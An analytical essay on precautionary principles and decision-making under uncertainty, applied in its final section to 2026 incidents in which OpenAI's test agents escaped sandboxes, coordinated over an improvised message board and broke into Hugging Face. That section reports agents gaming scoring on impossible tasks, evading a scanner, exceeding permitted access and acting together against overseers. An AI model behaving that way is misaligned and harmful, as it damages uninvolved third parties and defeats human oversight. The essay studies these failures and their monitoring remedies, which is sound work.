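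CFCs were a safety improvement when Thomas Midgley, who had earlier put lead in petrol, helped to develop them in 1928. Refrigerators then used gases that could poison people if they leaked. CFCs neither burned nor poisoned anyone, and Midgley demonstrated this by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. He was right about both properties, but the danger came from another one, their stability:

1. CFCs barely react with anything in the lower air, so they last for decades.
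2. They slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine.
3. A chlorine atom destroys a molecule of ozone, the gas that shields life from much of that light.
4. Further reactions set the chlorine free, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone in the atmosphere, some 46 years after CFCs were invented. Tests on refrigerators could not have revealed this. Chemists had known since early in the twentieth century that chlorine helps to break down ozone in the laboratory, but nobody had measured CFCs throughout the atmosphere until James Lovelock did so in the early 1970s, using his own very sensitive instrument. He saw no conceivable hazard in what he found. The case is hard to place in Hatamura's scheme, because it could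 count as either an unknown phenomenon or insufficient research.

After 1974 the explanation changes. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers kept selling CFCs for other uses and argued that the theory was unproven. In 1985, British scientists reported a seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica far larger than models had predicted. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve CFC production, and soon afterwards agreed to end it. Once a few large companies could sell substitutes, they had much less reason to resist limits.

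Of the three cases, CFCs are the best evidence that collective ignorance can cause serious harm for a long time. They also show that once the ignorance ends, companies can resist action as they did in the asbestos trade. The damage has proved mostly repairable, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. If the first visible sign had come after most of the ozone was gone, the 46 years of ignorance would have mattered far more than the 13 years of delay.

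### The search for false alarms

*Late Lessons* has an obvious selection bias. Its editors chose hazards that turned out to be real, which makes warnings look wise because the ones that came to nothing are missing. The cases show that governments sometimes react too slowly, but not that they usually do, or how many harmless products they would have banned if they had reacted faster. The 2001 volume says its editors looked for false alarms to include but had trouble finding convincing ones.

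Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner took up the problem in a review in 2007, and Hansen and Tickner returned to it in the 2013 volume. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which regulators had supposedly acted against a danger that was minor or didn't exist. They found 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four, or about 5 per cent:

- *Swine flu, 1976.* American officials feared a deadly epidemic and vaccinated about 45 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine probably gave several hundred people a paralysing nerve disease.
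- *Saccharin.* American regulators proposed a ban in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it did so in a way that doesn't apply to people.
- *Food irradiation.* Governments restricted the use of radiation to kill germs in food, although it has not proved dangerous to consumers.
- *Southern corn leaf blight.* After a fungus destroyed much of the American maize crop in 1970, officials prepared for further losses that did not follow.

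Hansen and his colleagues rejected the other 84 for several reasons. Some of the dangers were real, and scientists still disagreed about others. In some cases regulators had never acted, so there was no mistaken regulation to count. Some critics had defined the risk too narrowly, for example by considering only cancer, and others were really complaining that a ban had led people to use something worse.

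This is a strong reply to anyone who cites a long list of scares as proof that caution usually fails. But it doesn't show that 95 per cent of warnings are right, because the 88 cases were those that critics happened to mention rather than a sample of all regulations. The strict definition also leaves out real harms. If a scare makes the public abandon a safe product, people are worse off even when no regulator acts. A ban that makes people switch to a more dangerous substitute may be a worse mistake than a harmless false alarm.

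A false alarm is also less likely to be confirmed than a missed danger. If a harmful product stays on sale, it eventually produces victims who can be counted. But few people will pay to study a product they can't sell, so a mistaken ban may never be discovered. If regulators banned 40 harmless products and only one in ten ever got the evidence that would clear it, reviewers would confirm only four of the 40 false alarms.

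Hansen and his colleagues could reply that companies have the money and the incentive to clear their own products, but that is much less true of a medicine that a small firm gave up on than of a sweetener with a large market. A fairer test would take every warning that scientists published in a given past year, before anybody knew which were right, and follow them all for several decades.

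## How the cause of harm changes the case for precaution

Governments have often acted late on hazards that proved real, but people deciding about a new technology can't yet tell which warnings will prove right. They must use the evidence they have to decide whether to launch it, test it, wait or ban it. The best choice depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, and on whether ignorance, poor incentives or recklessness would cause it.

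Suppose a company has altered a soil microbe so that crops grow faster. Launching it would bring a gain of £100 million, but scientists estimate an 8 per cent chance that it would also do £1,100 million of harm to other plants, leaving a net loss of £1,000 million. Launching it now is worth 0.92 × £100 million − 0.08 × £1,000 million = £12 million on average, while never launching it is worth nothing. Someone who compared only these two options would launch.

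### Weak and strong precautionary principles

A *precautionary principle* is a rule that permits or requires protective action before anyone has proved a danger. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

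In January 1998, scientists, officials, lawyers and campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding version of the precautionary principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not it is serious or irreversible, and places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than the public.

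In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls weak versions of the principle, such as Rio's, a truism, since people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. But he thinks they are useful against anyone who demands certainty before acting, as the makers of leaded petrol did. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. Sunstein would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, while stronger evidence might justify telling the public or, if stronger still, imposing controls.

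The Wingspread version is harder to assess because it depends on what the proponent has to prove. Nobody could show that the microbe will never do any harm, but a good study might be enough to show that the chance of harm is below 1 per cent. Turner (2004) argues in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that every form of the principle, including this one, is vague.

### Whether the strong form forbids everything

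Sunstein mainly criticises a strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this rule forbids every option, because regulation carries such risks too. Strict testing keeps bad medicines off the market but also keeps good ones from patients who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water would lead some people to dig private wells, where the water was even worse. A ban on the microbe might leave farmers using more fertiliser, which pollutes rivers, so the strong form would forbid both the microbe and the ban.

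According to Sunstein, people overlook this because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so they notice the victims of a new product more than the people it would have helped. They also tend to assume that nature is safe and only human interference is dangerous.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the reply that Sunstein is attacking a straw man, because most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers and the harms from acting and from not acting are rarely equal. This reply is fair for many products, but it doesn't help when both choices could be disastrous, as when deciding whether to use a hastily tested vaccine during a deadly epidemic.

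The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in 2006. It starts from *maximin*, under which people compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, this would be absurdly timid. Someone would have to prefer a choice that pays 6 or 7 to one that pays 5 or 15, even if the 15 were almost certain. Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

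- People can't reliably estimate the probabilities.
- They care little about any gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, all scholars of precaution seem to agree on something like the last condition, that a threat must be a realistic possibility.

Gardiner's rule avoids Sunstein's objection because the rule applies only when one option is acceptable even at its worst. It wouldn't apply to the microbe, because scientists have estimated the chance of harm. If they had no idea how likely harm was, and farmers could do nearly as well without the microbe, the rule would require farmers not to use it.

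The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision easy. Several decision rules agree with maximin under them, so Gardiner's case offers little guidance for harder decisions. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better.

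An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how cautious rules can disagree. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it. The iron would also do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the outcomes are:

| | Iron would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
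|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Someone who follows maximin does nothing, because the worst case is −12 for doing nothing and −17 for adding iron. Someone who follows another cautious rule, *minimax regret*, chooses the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best choice available. Doing nothing could fall short by 7, if the iron would have saved the lake, while adding iron could fall short by only 5, so this person adds the iron.

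Steel's own solution is to vary the details of the principle from case to case. Each version states how bad a harm must be, how strong the evidence must be and what precaution follows. Decision makers choose among versions by two tests. Under *consistency*, a version that calls for a precaution must not also imply that they should avoid it. Under *efficiency*, they prefer the cheaper of the precautions that pass the first test. They must also reject any version that lets scientific uncertainty cause endless delay.

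Suppose the version of the precautionary principle is "if there is some scientific evidence that a product could do catastrophic harm, test it first". Testing the microbe costs money and delays a useful product, but neither is a catastrophe, so the precaution is consistent. A long delay to a vaccine during a deadly epidemic would be inconsistent, because the delay could itself be catastrophic. Steel applies the same reasoning to climate change. He argues that it could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would reduce the world's output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050.

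This is a good answer to the charge that precaution contradicts itself. But a reviewer of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objected that Steel never says clearly what makes a harm catastrophic or irreversible, and the consistency test depends on such words. The reviewer also thought Steel would count the same danger two or three times, because scientists would lean towards caution when they judged the evidence, and regulators would do so again when they chose a rule and applied it.

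None of these rules takes account of how much people would learn by waiting, although this often matters more than anything else.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose the company waits while scientists study the microbe. Waiting reduces all later gains and losses by a tenth, because farmers will use the microbe for less time before something better replaces it. If the study shows whether the microbe is safe, farmers use it only if it is, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 0.92 × 100 = £82.8 million. If the study shows nothing and the company launches anyway, the plan is worth 0.9 × 12 = £10.8 million.

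A wasted delay therefore costs £1.2 million, while a successful one gains £70.8 million. If the chance of learning the truth is *q*, waiting is worth £(10.8 + 72*q*) million. This exceeds the £12 million from launching now if *q* is above 1.2 ÷ 72, or about 1.7 per cent. Even a poor study with a 20 per cent chance of detecting harm would make waiting worth £25.2 million, more than twice as much as launching now.

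The *value of information* is economists' term for the extra amount people can expect to gain by learning something before they decide. The gain comes from being able to change the decision, so a study has no value if the company would do the same thing whatever the result. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since all these figures are simple averages.

The kind of ignorance affects how long a delay should last. If the answer is already in a handbook, finding it might cost only 1 per cent of the value, and the plan would then be worth 0.99 × £92 million = £91.1 million. If nobody has the answer, scientists need to study the question. If nobody has thought of the right question, as with the glue in the early Boeing 737s, a study may take years and still miss the danger.

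The case for waiting is also weaker when harm is less likely. If the chance that the microbe is harmful were 1 per cent, launching now would be worth £89 million. Waiting would be worth £89.1 million if the study were certain to establish whether the microbe is harmful, and £80.1 million if it revealed nothing. Waiting would therefore be better than launching now only if the study had more than a 98.9 per cent chance of success. Deutsch's complaint that precaution delays useful knowledge is a good one for products this safe.

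### Choices that people can't undo

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, explains why waiting can be so valuable. They considered land that people could either preserve or develop. People who preserve the land can still develop it later, but development can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, they should sometimes preserve it even when development looks better on average today.

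Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the *irreversibility effect*. He showed that people who replace uncertain amounts with their averages, and then plan as if the averages were certain, will make irreversible choices too often. Someone who did this with the microbe would launch now, because £12 million for launching now is more than £10.8 million for launching later. This comparison leaves out the chance to cancel the launch after a bad result, which can add as much as £72 million.

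The result depends on the harm being irreversible. Suppose people would always notice the harm after a launch and could withdraw the microbe when only a tenth of the loss had occurred. Launching now would then be worth 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 100 = £84 million, slightly more than waiting for even a perfect study.

Expected learning can also justify less caution, as Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000). In their model, people consume something now that may do damage later, and they learn more about the damage before deciding how much to consume next. Expecting to learn gives them a reason to consume less now, to keep their options open. But it also means they will cope better with any damage from what they consume now, which is a reason to consume a little more.

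In a common model of people's preferences, how the prospect of learning more should affect caution now depends on how much people dislike risk, which economists measure as *relative risk aversion*. Someone with a value of 1 is indifferent between keeping his wealth and a fifty-fifty gamble that either doubles or halves it. People below 1 should be more cautious now if they expect to learn more, and people above 1 should be less cautious. Many estimates for real people are above 1, so the second case matters in practice.

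A simpler case shows how this can happen even to someone who doesn't mind risk. Suppose that using a solvent brings in £30 million but has an 8 per cent chance of causing £1,000 million of damage, which a £100 million clean-up would prevent. If people will never learn whether the solvent is dangerous, they shouldn't use it, because they would lose an average of £50 million without the clean-up and £70 million with it. If they will learn in time, they can use it now and clean up only if necessary. The clean-up then costs £8 million on average, leaving an average gain of £22 million.

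Expecting to know more in ten years is a reason to stop if people won't be able to undo the harm by then, and a reason to carry on if they will still be able to fix it cheaply.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People can't always learn about a technology without using it. In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its life, and that by the time they appear, people often depend on the technology too heavily to control it easily. He called this the "dilemma of control". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, part of the reason is that early technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only after people have put them into products and used them widely.

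For example, by the time there was strong evidence that leaded petrol was harmful, manufacturers had designed engines around it and oil companies had built refineries to make it.

The microbe example illustrates the dilemma numerically. Let *r* be the chance that, if the microbe is harmful, people notice the harm after launch and withdraw it when only a tenth of the loss has occurred. Launching now is then worth 12 + 72*r*, in £ million. If *q* is the chance of learning the truth before launch, waiting is worth 82.8*q* + 0.9 × (1 − *q*) × (12 + 72*r*), because people may also catch the harm in time if they launch after a study that revealed nothing. If *r* is 5 per cent, waiting is better when *q* is above about 2.3 per cent, but if *r* is 50 per cent, *q* has to be above about 12 per cent. Collingridge's worry is that *q* and *r* may both be low. If *q* is 10 per cent and *r* is 5 per cent,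 waiting is worth £20.9 million and launching now £15.6 million, both far below the £82.8 million that waiting would be worth with a perfect study.

Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little cost, rather than rely on better prediction. A company might design the microbe to die unless farmers keep feeding it a particular nutrient. If that raised *r* from 5 to 50 per cent, launching now would be worth £48 million, even though nobody would know any more about the danger.

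His dilemma often holds, but not always. Tests on rabbits could have revealed thalidomide's danger before it was sold, and the maker was able to stop selling the drug quickly, though too late for thousands of children. For each technology, people need to ask separately how much they could learn beforehand, whether they could stop using it afterwards, and whether stopping would repair the harm.

### Trial and error

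The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought regulators were too afraid of mistakes. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he criticised "trial without error", a policy under which nobody may try anything until somebody shows that it is safe. Under that rule, people make fewer new mistakes, but they also learn less and lose inventions that would have made them safer. Wildavsky accepted that people should guard against dangers they can predict well. For the many dangers they can't, he recommended trying things, correcting mistakes and building up the wealth and skill to recover from surprises.

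A small trial can be better than either launching or waiting. Suppose farmers first use the microbe on a small part of the land, and the trial shows for certain whether it is safe. A safe microbe brings £5 million during the trial and £90 million afterwards. A harmful one does £50 million of damage before the farmers stop, if damage is proportional to use. The trial is worth 0.92 × 95 − 0.08 × 50 = £83.4 million, slightly more than waiting for a study that is certain to succeed. The trial may also be more likely to succeed than a laboratory study, which can miss what happens in real soil.

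But if a harmful microbe survives the winter and spreads to every farm, people learn of the harm too late to prevent it, and the trial leads to the full loss of £1,000 million. The trial is then worth 0.92 × 95 − 0.08 × 1,000 = £7.4 million, which is less than launching at once.

A trial also fails if the harm appears too slowly. The damage from asbestos and DES took many years to show, so a short trial would have made them look safe. If the microbe's trial reveals nothing and the company then launches, the plan is worth £11.4 million, which is again less than the value of launching at once.

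| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Never launch | £0 |
| Small trial, but a harmful microbe spreads everywhere | £7.4 million |
| Wait and learn nothing | £10.8 million |
| Small trial that reveals nothing | £11.4 million |
| Launch now | £12 million |
| Wait and learn the truth | £82.8 million |
| Small trial that reveals the truth, with harm in proportion to use | £83.4 million |

The philosopher Robert Goodin made a similar point against nuclear power in 1980, arguing that trial and error is suitable only if the errors are small and people can recognise them in time to change course. Most products meet these conditions, so Wildavsky's advice is good for them. For the few that don't, people have to learn by other means, such as experiments in sealed laboratories or experience with related, less dangerous technologies.

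### When the company gains from the harm

So far, the decision maker has counted every gain and loss. Suppose instead that the company keeps the whole gain of £100 million but pays for only 5 per cent of any harm. Under Shavell's model, this could happen if the company is liable for all the harm but owns only £55 million. Launching a microbe it knows is harmful would then earn the company 100 − 0.05 × 1,100 = £45 million. The study that was worth so much to a public-spirited decision maker is worth nothing to the company, because it would launch whatever the study found.

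The company will hold back a microbe it knows is harmful only if it bears more than 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9.1 per cent, of the harm. But that isn't enough to make it wait and find out. By launching now, it expects to earn 100 minus 88 times its share of the harm. By waiting for a study that reveals the truth, it earns £82.8 million. Waiting is better for the company only if its share is above about 19.5 per cent:

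| Share of the harm the company bears | If it knows the microbe is harmful | If it could wait to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9.1% | Launches | Launches now |
| 9.1% to 19.5% | Holds back | Launches now |
| Above 19.5% | Holds back | Waits |

A company in the middle row would act on evidence of harm if it had any, but it won't delay a launch to get it. Someone else has to do the research, or the law has to require the company to do it before launch.

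The middle row can also produce the overdetermined harm described in the first section. Suppose a company doesn't know the microbe is harmful and bears 5 per cent of the harm. Telling it the truth wouldn't stop the launch, because its share is so small. Raising its share to 15 per cent wouldn't either, because it would launch before finding out about the harm. Doing both would prevent the harm, but an official who tried each reform alone would conclude that neither works.

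The Wingspread burden of proof makes the most sense as a remedy for this problem. A company that can't sell its product until it produces evidence has a reason to look for some. Sunstein cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who thinks the proponent is best placed to produce the information but warns that shifting the burden can lead to over-regulation. The company also has a reason to produce evidence that favors its product. The agreement that let General Motors approve the Bureau of Mines results shows why somebody independent should run the study or at least check it.

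Rio's version does less here. It removes a government's excuse for waiting, but it leaves the company's profits as they were.

Competition makes waiting even less attractive. Suppose that a company that waits for the study earns nothing if a rival launches first. A company that bears all the harm expects only £12 million from launching now, so it would still wait unless it thought the chance of losing the market was above about 86 per cent. A company that bears 20 per cent of the harm expects £82.4 million from launching now, so it would wait only if it thought that chance was below about 0.5 per cent. Unlike a voluntary pause by one company, a limit that binds every competitor removes the risk that a rival will launch first.

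### When the question is who may decide

A reckless company might launch even if it had to pay for all the harm. Its founder may know about the 8 per cent chance and the £1,100 million bill but care more about being first. If he makes the decision after a pause and ignores the results, the pause is worth £10.8 million, the same as one that produces no new information. More research and higher damages won't stop him, so somebody else must be able to refuse permission.

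A complete ban would stop him, but it isn't obviously right, because a ban has a value of zero, while even a reckless launch is worth £12 million on average. A ban is better only when the chance of harm is above 9.1 per cent. The share of harm that makes a company hold back is also 9.1 per cent, because both calculations compare a gain of £100 million with a fraction of £1,100 million.

People can reasonably prefer a ban at 8 per cent if they weigh bad outcomes more heavily than good ones. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two justifications for this. One is that nobody can give a precise probability, so it is better to assume an unfavourable one. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are known. If either reason led people to treat the 8 per cent as 10, launching now would be worth −£10 million and they would choose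 the ban.

Giving the decision to an independent reviewer is usually better than a ban, even if the reviewer makes many mistakes. Suppose the review takes as long as the study, and the reviewer approves a fifth of harmful microbes and refuses a fifth of safe ones. The review is worth 0.9 × (0.92 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.08 × 0.2 × 1,000) = £51.8 million, more than four times the value of launching now. It is still better than launching now if the reviewer is wrong less than about 46 per cent of the time.

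This makes review look easier than it is. A reviewer who relies on the company's own tests may repeat its mistakes, and one who expects blame only for harmful approvals may refuse too many safe products. A founder who can move his laboratory abroad may escape review altogether. When the chance of harm is 8 per cent, review has an advantage mainly because launching without it is worth so little. If the chance were 1 per cent, the same reviewer would make society worse off, because the benefits lost through mistaken refusals would exceed the harm prevented.

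The Wingspread Statement also calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be affected. Such a process often does little to resolve ignorance, since a vote can't reveal what a microbe does in soil. It matters much more when the problem is recklessness, because the people in danger may weigh the gain and the harm quite differently from a company founder developing the technology.

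### Matching the remedy to the cause

Most real cases have more than one cause, so decision makers may need remedies from several rows of this table. A remedy in the last column may still help when another cause is present.

| Cause | What tends to work | What tends to fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Local ignorance | Warnings, training, expert inspections and a short delay to find the answer | New research into what others already know |
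| Collective ignorance of a known question | Studies before launch, or small trials if harm is limited and appears quickly | Delay without research, or trials of something that can spread |
| Collective ignorance that nobody has noticed | Varied tests, monitoring and designs that people can easily withdraw | Tests that rest on the designers' own assumptions |
| Poor incentives | Damages with compulsory insurance, or required precautions | More information, or damages that the company can't pay |
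| Competition | Limits that bind every competitor, and cheaper precautions | A voluntary pause by one company |
| Wilful ignorance and manufactured doubt | Compulsory independent studies and public data | Waiting for the company to find proof of harm |
| Recklessness | Licences, or a veto for people who don't share the decision maker's motives | A pause after which the same person decides |

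## What caused the AI incidents of 2026

In the microbe example, a study before launch took time but hurt nobody. AI companies can't count on their tests being harmless. During tests in 2026, several companies' AI agents broke into computers belonging to other organisations. An *AI agent* is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, such as running code or opening web pages. To judge what caused each incident, we need to ask what people knew beforehand, what they could easily have found out, who was harmed and who decided to go ahead.

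### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 such tasks, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer with no internet access. But according to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Most of these agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release.

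OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

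The trouble began mostly with tasks that may have no solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents given such tasks looked for another way to get a passing mark. They soon worked out the answers, but assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the attack did not raise their marks.

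Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors looked at how the test was marked. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a summary of a Fortune article, reports that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted failure or the scorer caught it cheating. The agent resembles Shavell's firm with few assets, which has little more to lose. If a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0 and cheating works one time in ten, an agent with an impossible task scores 0.1 on average by cheating and 0 by admitting failure. A penalty of more than about 0.11 for getting caught would make admitting failure the better choice.

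Test scores don't change a model unless its developer also trains it on them. But OpenAI found that it had rewarded similar shortcuts during training, and that agents took them more often as one training run went on. This is poor reward design, which differs from the poor incentives discussed earlier. People chose the rewards, so we still have to ask what they knew and what they stood to gain.

### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

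OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble several times before they connected their tests with the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage still didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the ExploitGym tests and the message board | On-call staff advised that the tests need not stop |
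| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | Staff stopped the tests and, the next day, linked them to Hugging Face |

This was local ignorance, as defined earlier, all within one company. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge eight days later did not know about it.

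OpenAI also had a more general warning from the behaviour of another internal model, built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that staff had told the model to post some results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on a public website. On another task, it got round a scanner that had blocked it from going after other systems' private solutions. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

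OpenAI responded well to that episode. It paused its employees' access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It had restored limited access some weeks before the post appeared. So by about the time of the July tests, people at OpenAI knew that a persistent model could break out of a sandbox and knew a way to watch for it.

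People disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the attack itself. One of the outside investigators wrote an essay for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Both may be right. Hardly anyone expected hundreds of agents in separate tests to organise themselves, but to prevent the attack, OpenAI only had to expect that agents might get out again, as they had in May and June. Aloha Airlines was in much the same position with its corroded joints.

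Part of the ignorance was collective, because the agents used software flaws that nobody had reported before. On 5 July, however, responders found that agents had already exploited one such flaw. They closed it and told the software's maker, but they apparently didn't ask why the agents kept looking for flaws or whether they would find another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company at first understood even the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security problem. A security team can patch a flaw, but the patch doesn't change a model's tendency to search for others.

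### What a cheap check would have found

Before the incident, OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read the reasoning its models write out as they work. It ran them on many training runs and most of its employees' coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitoring system in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

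There are two reasons to discount this estimate. First, OpenAI had improved its monitors after the attack to look for the kinds of behaviour it involved, so the August version reflected hindsight. Second, an alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff traced an alert to the right tests but let them continue.

After the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the Wingspread Statement, this rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It would probably have affected the decision of 27 June more than a better monitor would have.

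Other checks would have taken even less effort and no new research. Staff could have used OpenAI's own records to find the tasks no model had ever solved, then removed those tasks or told agents that they could stop. Somebody could also have passed the May observation to the people who handled security incidents.

### Who bore the cost and who decided

Hugging Face had to find and repair the damage. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to the tests. The harm was limited, but Hugging Face had no say in the tests and gained nothing from them.

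The incident also hurt OpenAI, which paused some training and moved staff to security work at what it calls significant cost. But a company may still underestimate such costs beforehand if it expects to bear them only after a disaster.

The penalties California is asking for, $2,500 against each of two defendants for every violation it proves, may do little to change this. OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the computing credits that Wijk and colleagues estimate they used during their investigation. A court could count violations very differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. California also wants an order to change how the company works, which could cost far more.

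The on-call staff gave the advice of 27 June, but OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart of 7 July or what information they had. It has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one, which suggests that the old rules were not entirely clear.

California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. Ignorance of the escape can't explain that delay. In August, OpenAI had said it was still building fully automatic shutdown, so it had restarted some work before finishing that safeguard. That may have been reasonable if the likely harm was small, but OpenAI was choosing to take a known risk.

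### Incidents elsewhere

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. A breach during a test can have a much simpler cause than the one at Hugging Face, such as somebody leaving open a connection that should have been closed. A colleague with a checklist could notice that mistake, and preventing it takes no scientific discovery. But the mistake does more damage than it once would have, because a weaker model would probably not have used the connection.

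The public has learned about these incidents slowly. OpenAI named itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, only a day after it made the connection, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first public account of the agents' message board to 5 August, some ten weeks after an OpenAI team had seen one. The delay may have mattered, because OpenAI's timeline shows that agents were already using other people's leaked login details on Hugging Face in May. If OpenAI had traced that activity at the time and told Hugging Face, both companies would have had weeks to prepare.

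According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control when California sued, though it acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. California also alleges unauthorised access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and says that agents reached Australian government websites, among other places. Many of the incidents may have hurt nobody, since a loss of control need not be a successful attack, but outsiders can't check this while most of the descriptions remain private.

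Other counts differ because people define an incident differently. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By mid-October, Fortune was reporting more than 100 incidents. That same month, the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Adding these figures would count some incidents more than once.

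### Accidents, misuse and indifference

Writers on AI risk often sort harms into accidents, misuse and indifference. An accident is harm that nobody intended. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to do damage. Indifference means that a developer expects a project to harm other people but goes ahead because it serves some other aim.

Under this scheme, the Hugging Face attack looks like an accident, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it. The agents' actions resembled misuse, but no human told them to attack Hugging Face. California is in effect alleging indifference. It says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment, because its culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

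The word "accident" means only that nobody wanted the harm. It covers both a failure that no expert could have predicted and one that a colleague had seen six weeks earlier, although the first calls for research and the second for a better way of passing on warnings. "Indifference" is more specific, but proving it requires knowing what the decision makers expected.

The scheme also can't distinguish local ignorance from pressure to move fast. In the case of the 27 June advice, the on-call staff may not have known what the other team saw in May, or they may have known enough to worry but been reluctant to interrupt an expensive test while colleagues waited for results. Both explanations fit the record, which shows an alert followed by a decision to continue. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the staff would have stopped if somebody had told them about May, or if stopping had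 wasted no time or money. OpenAI has not published an answer to either question.

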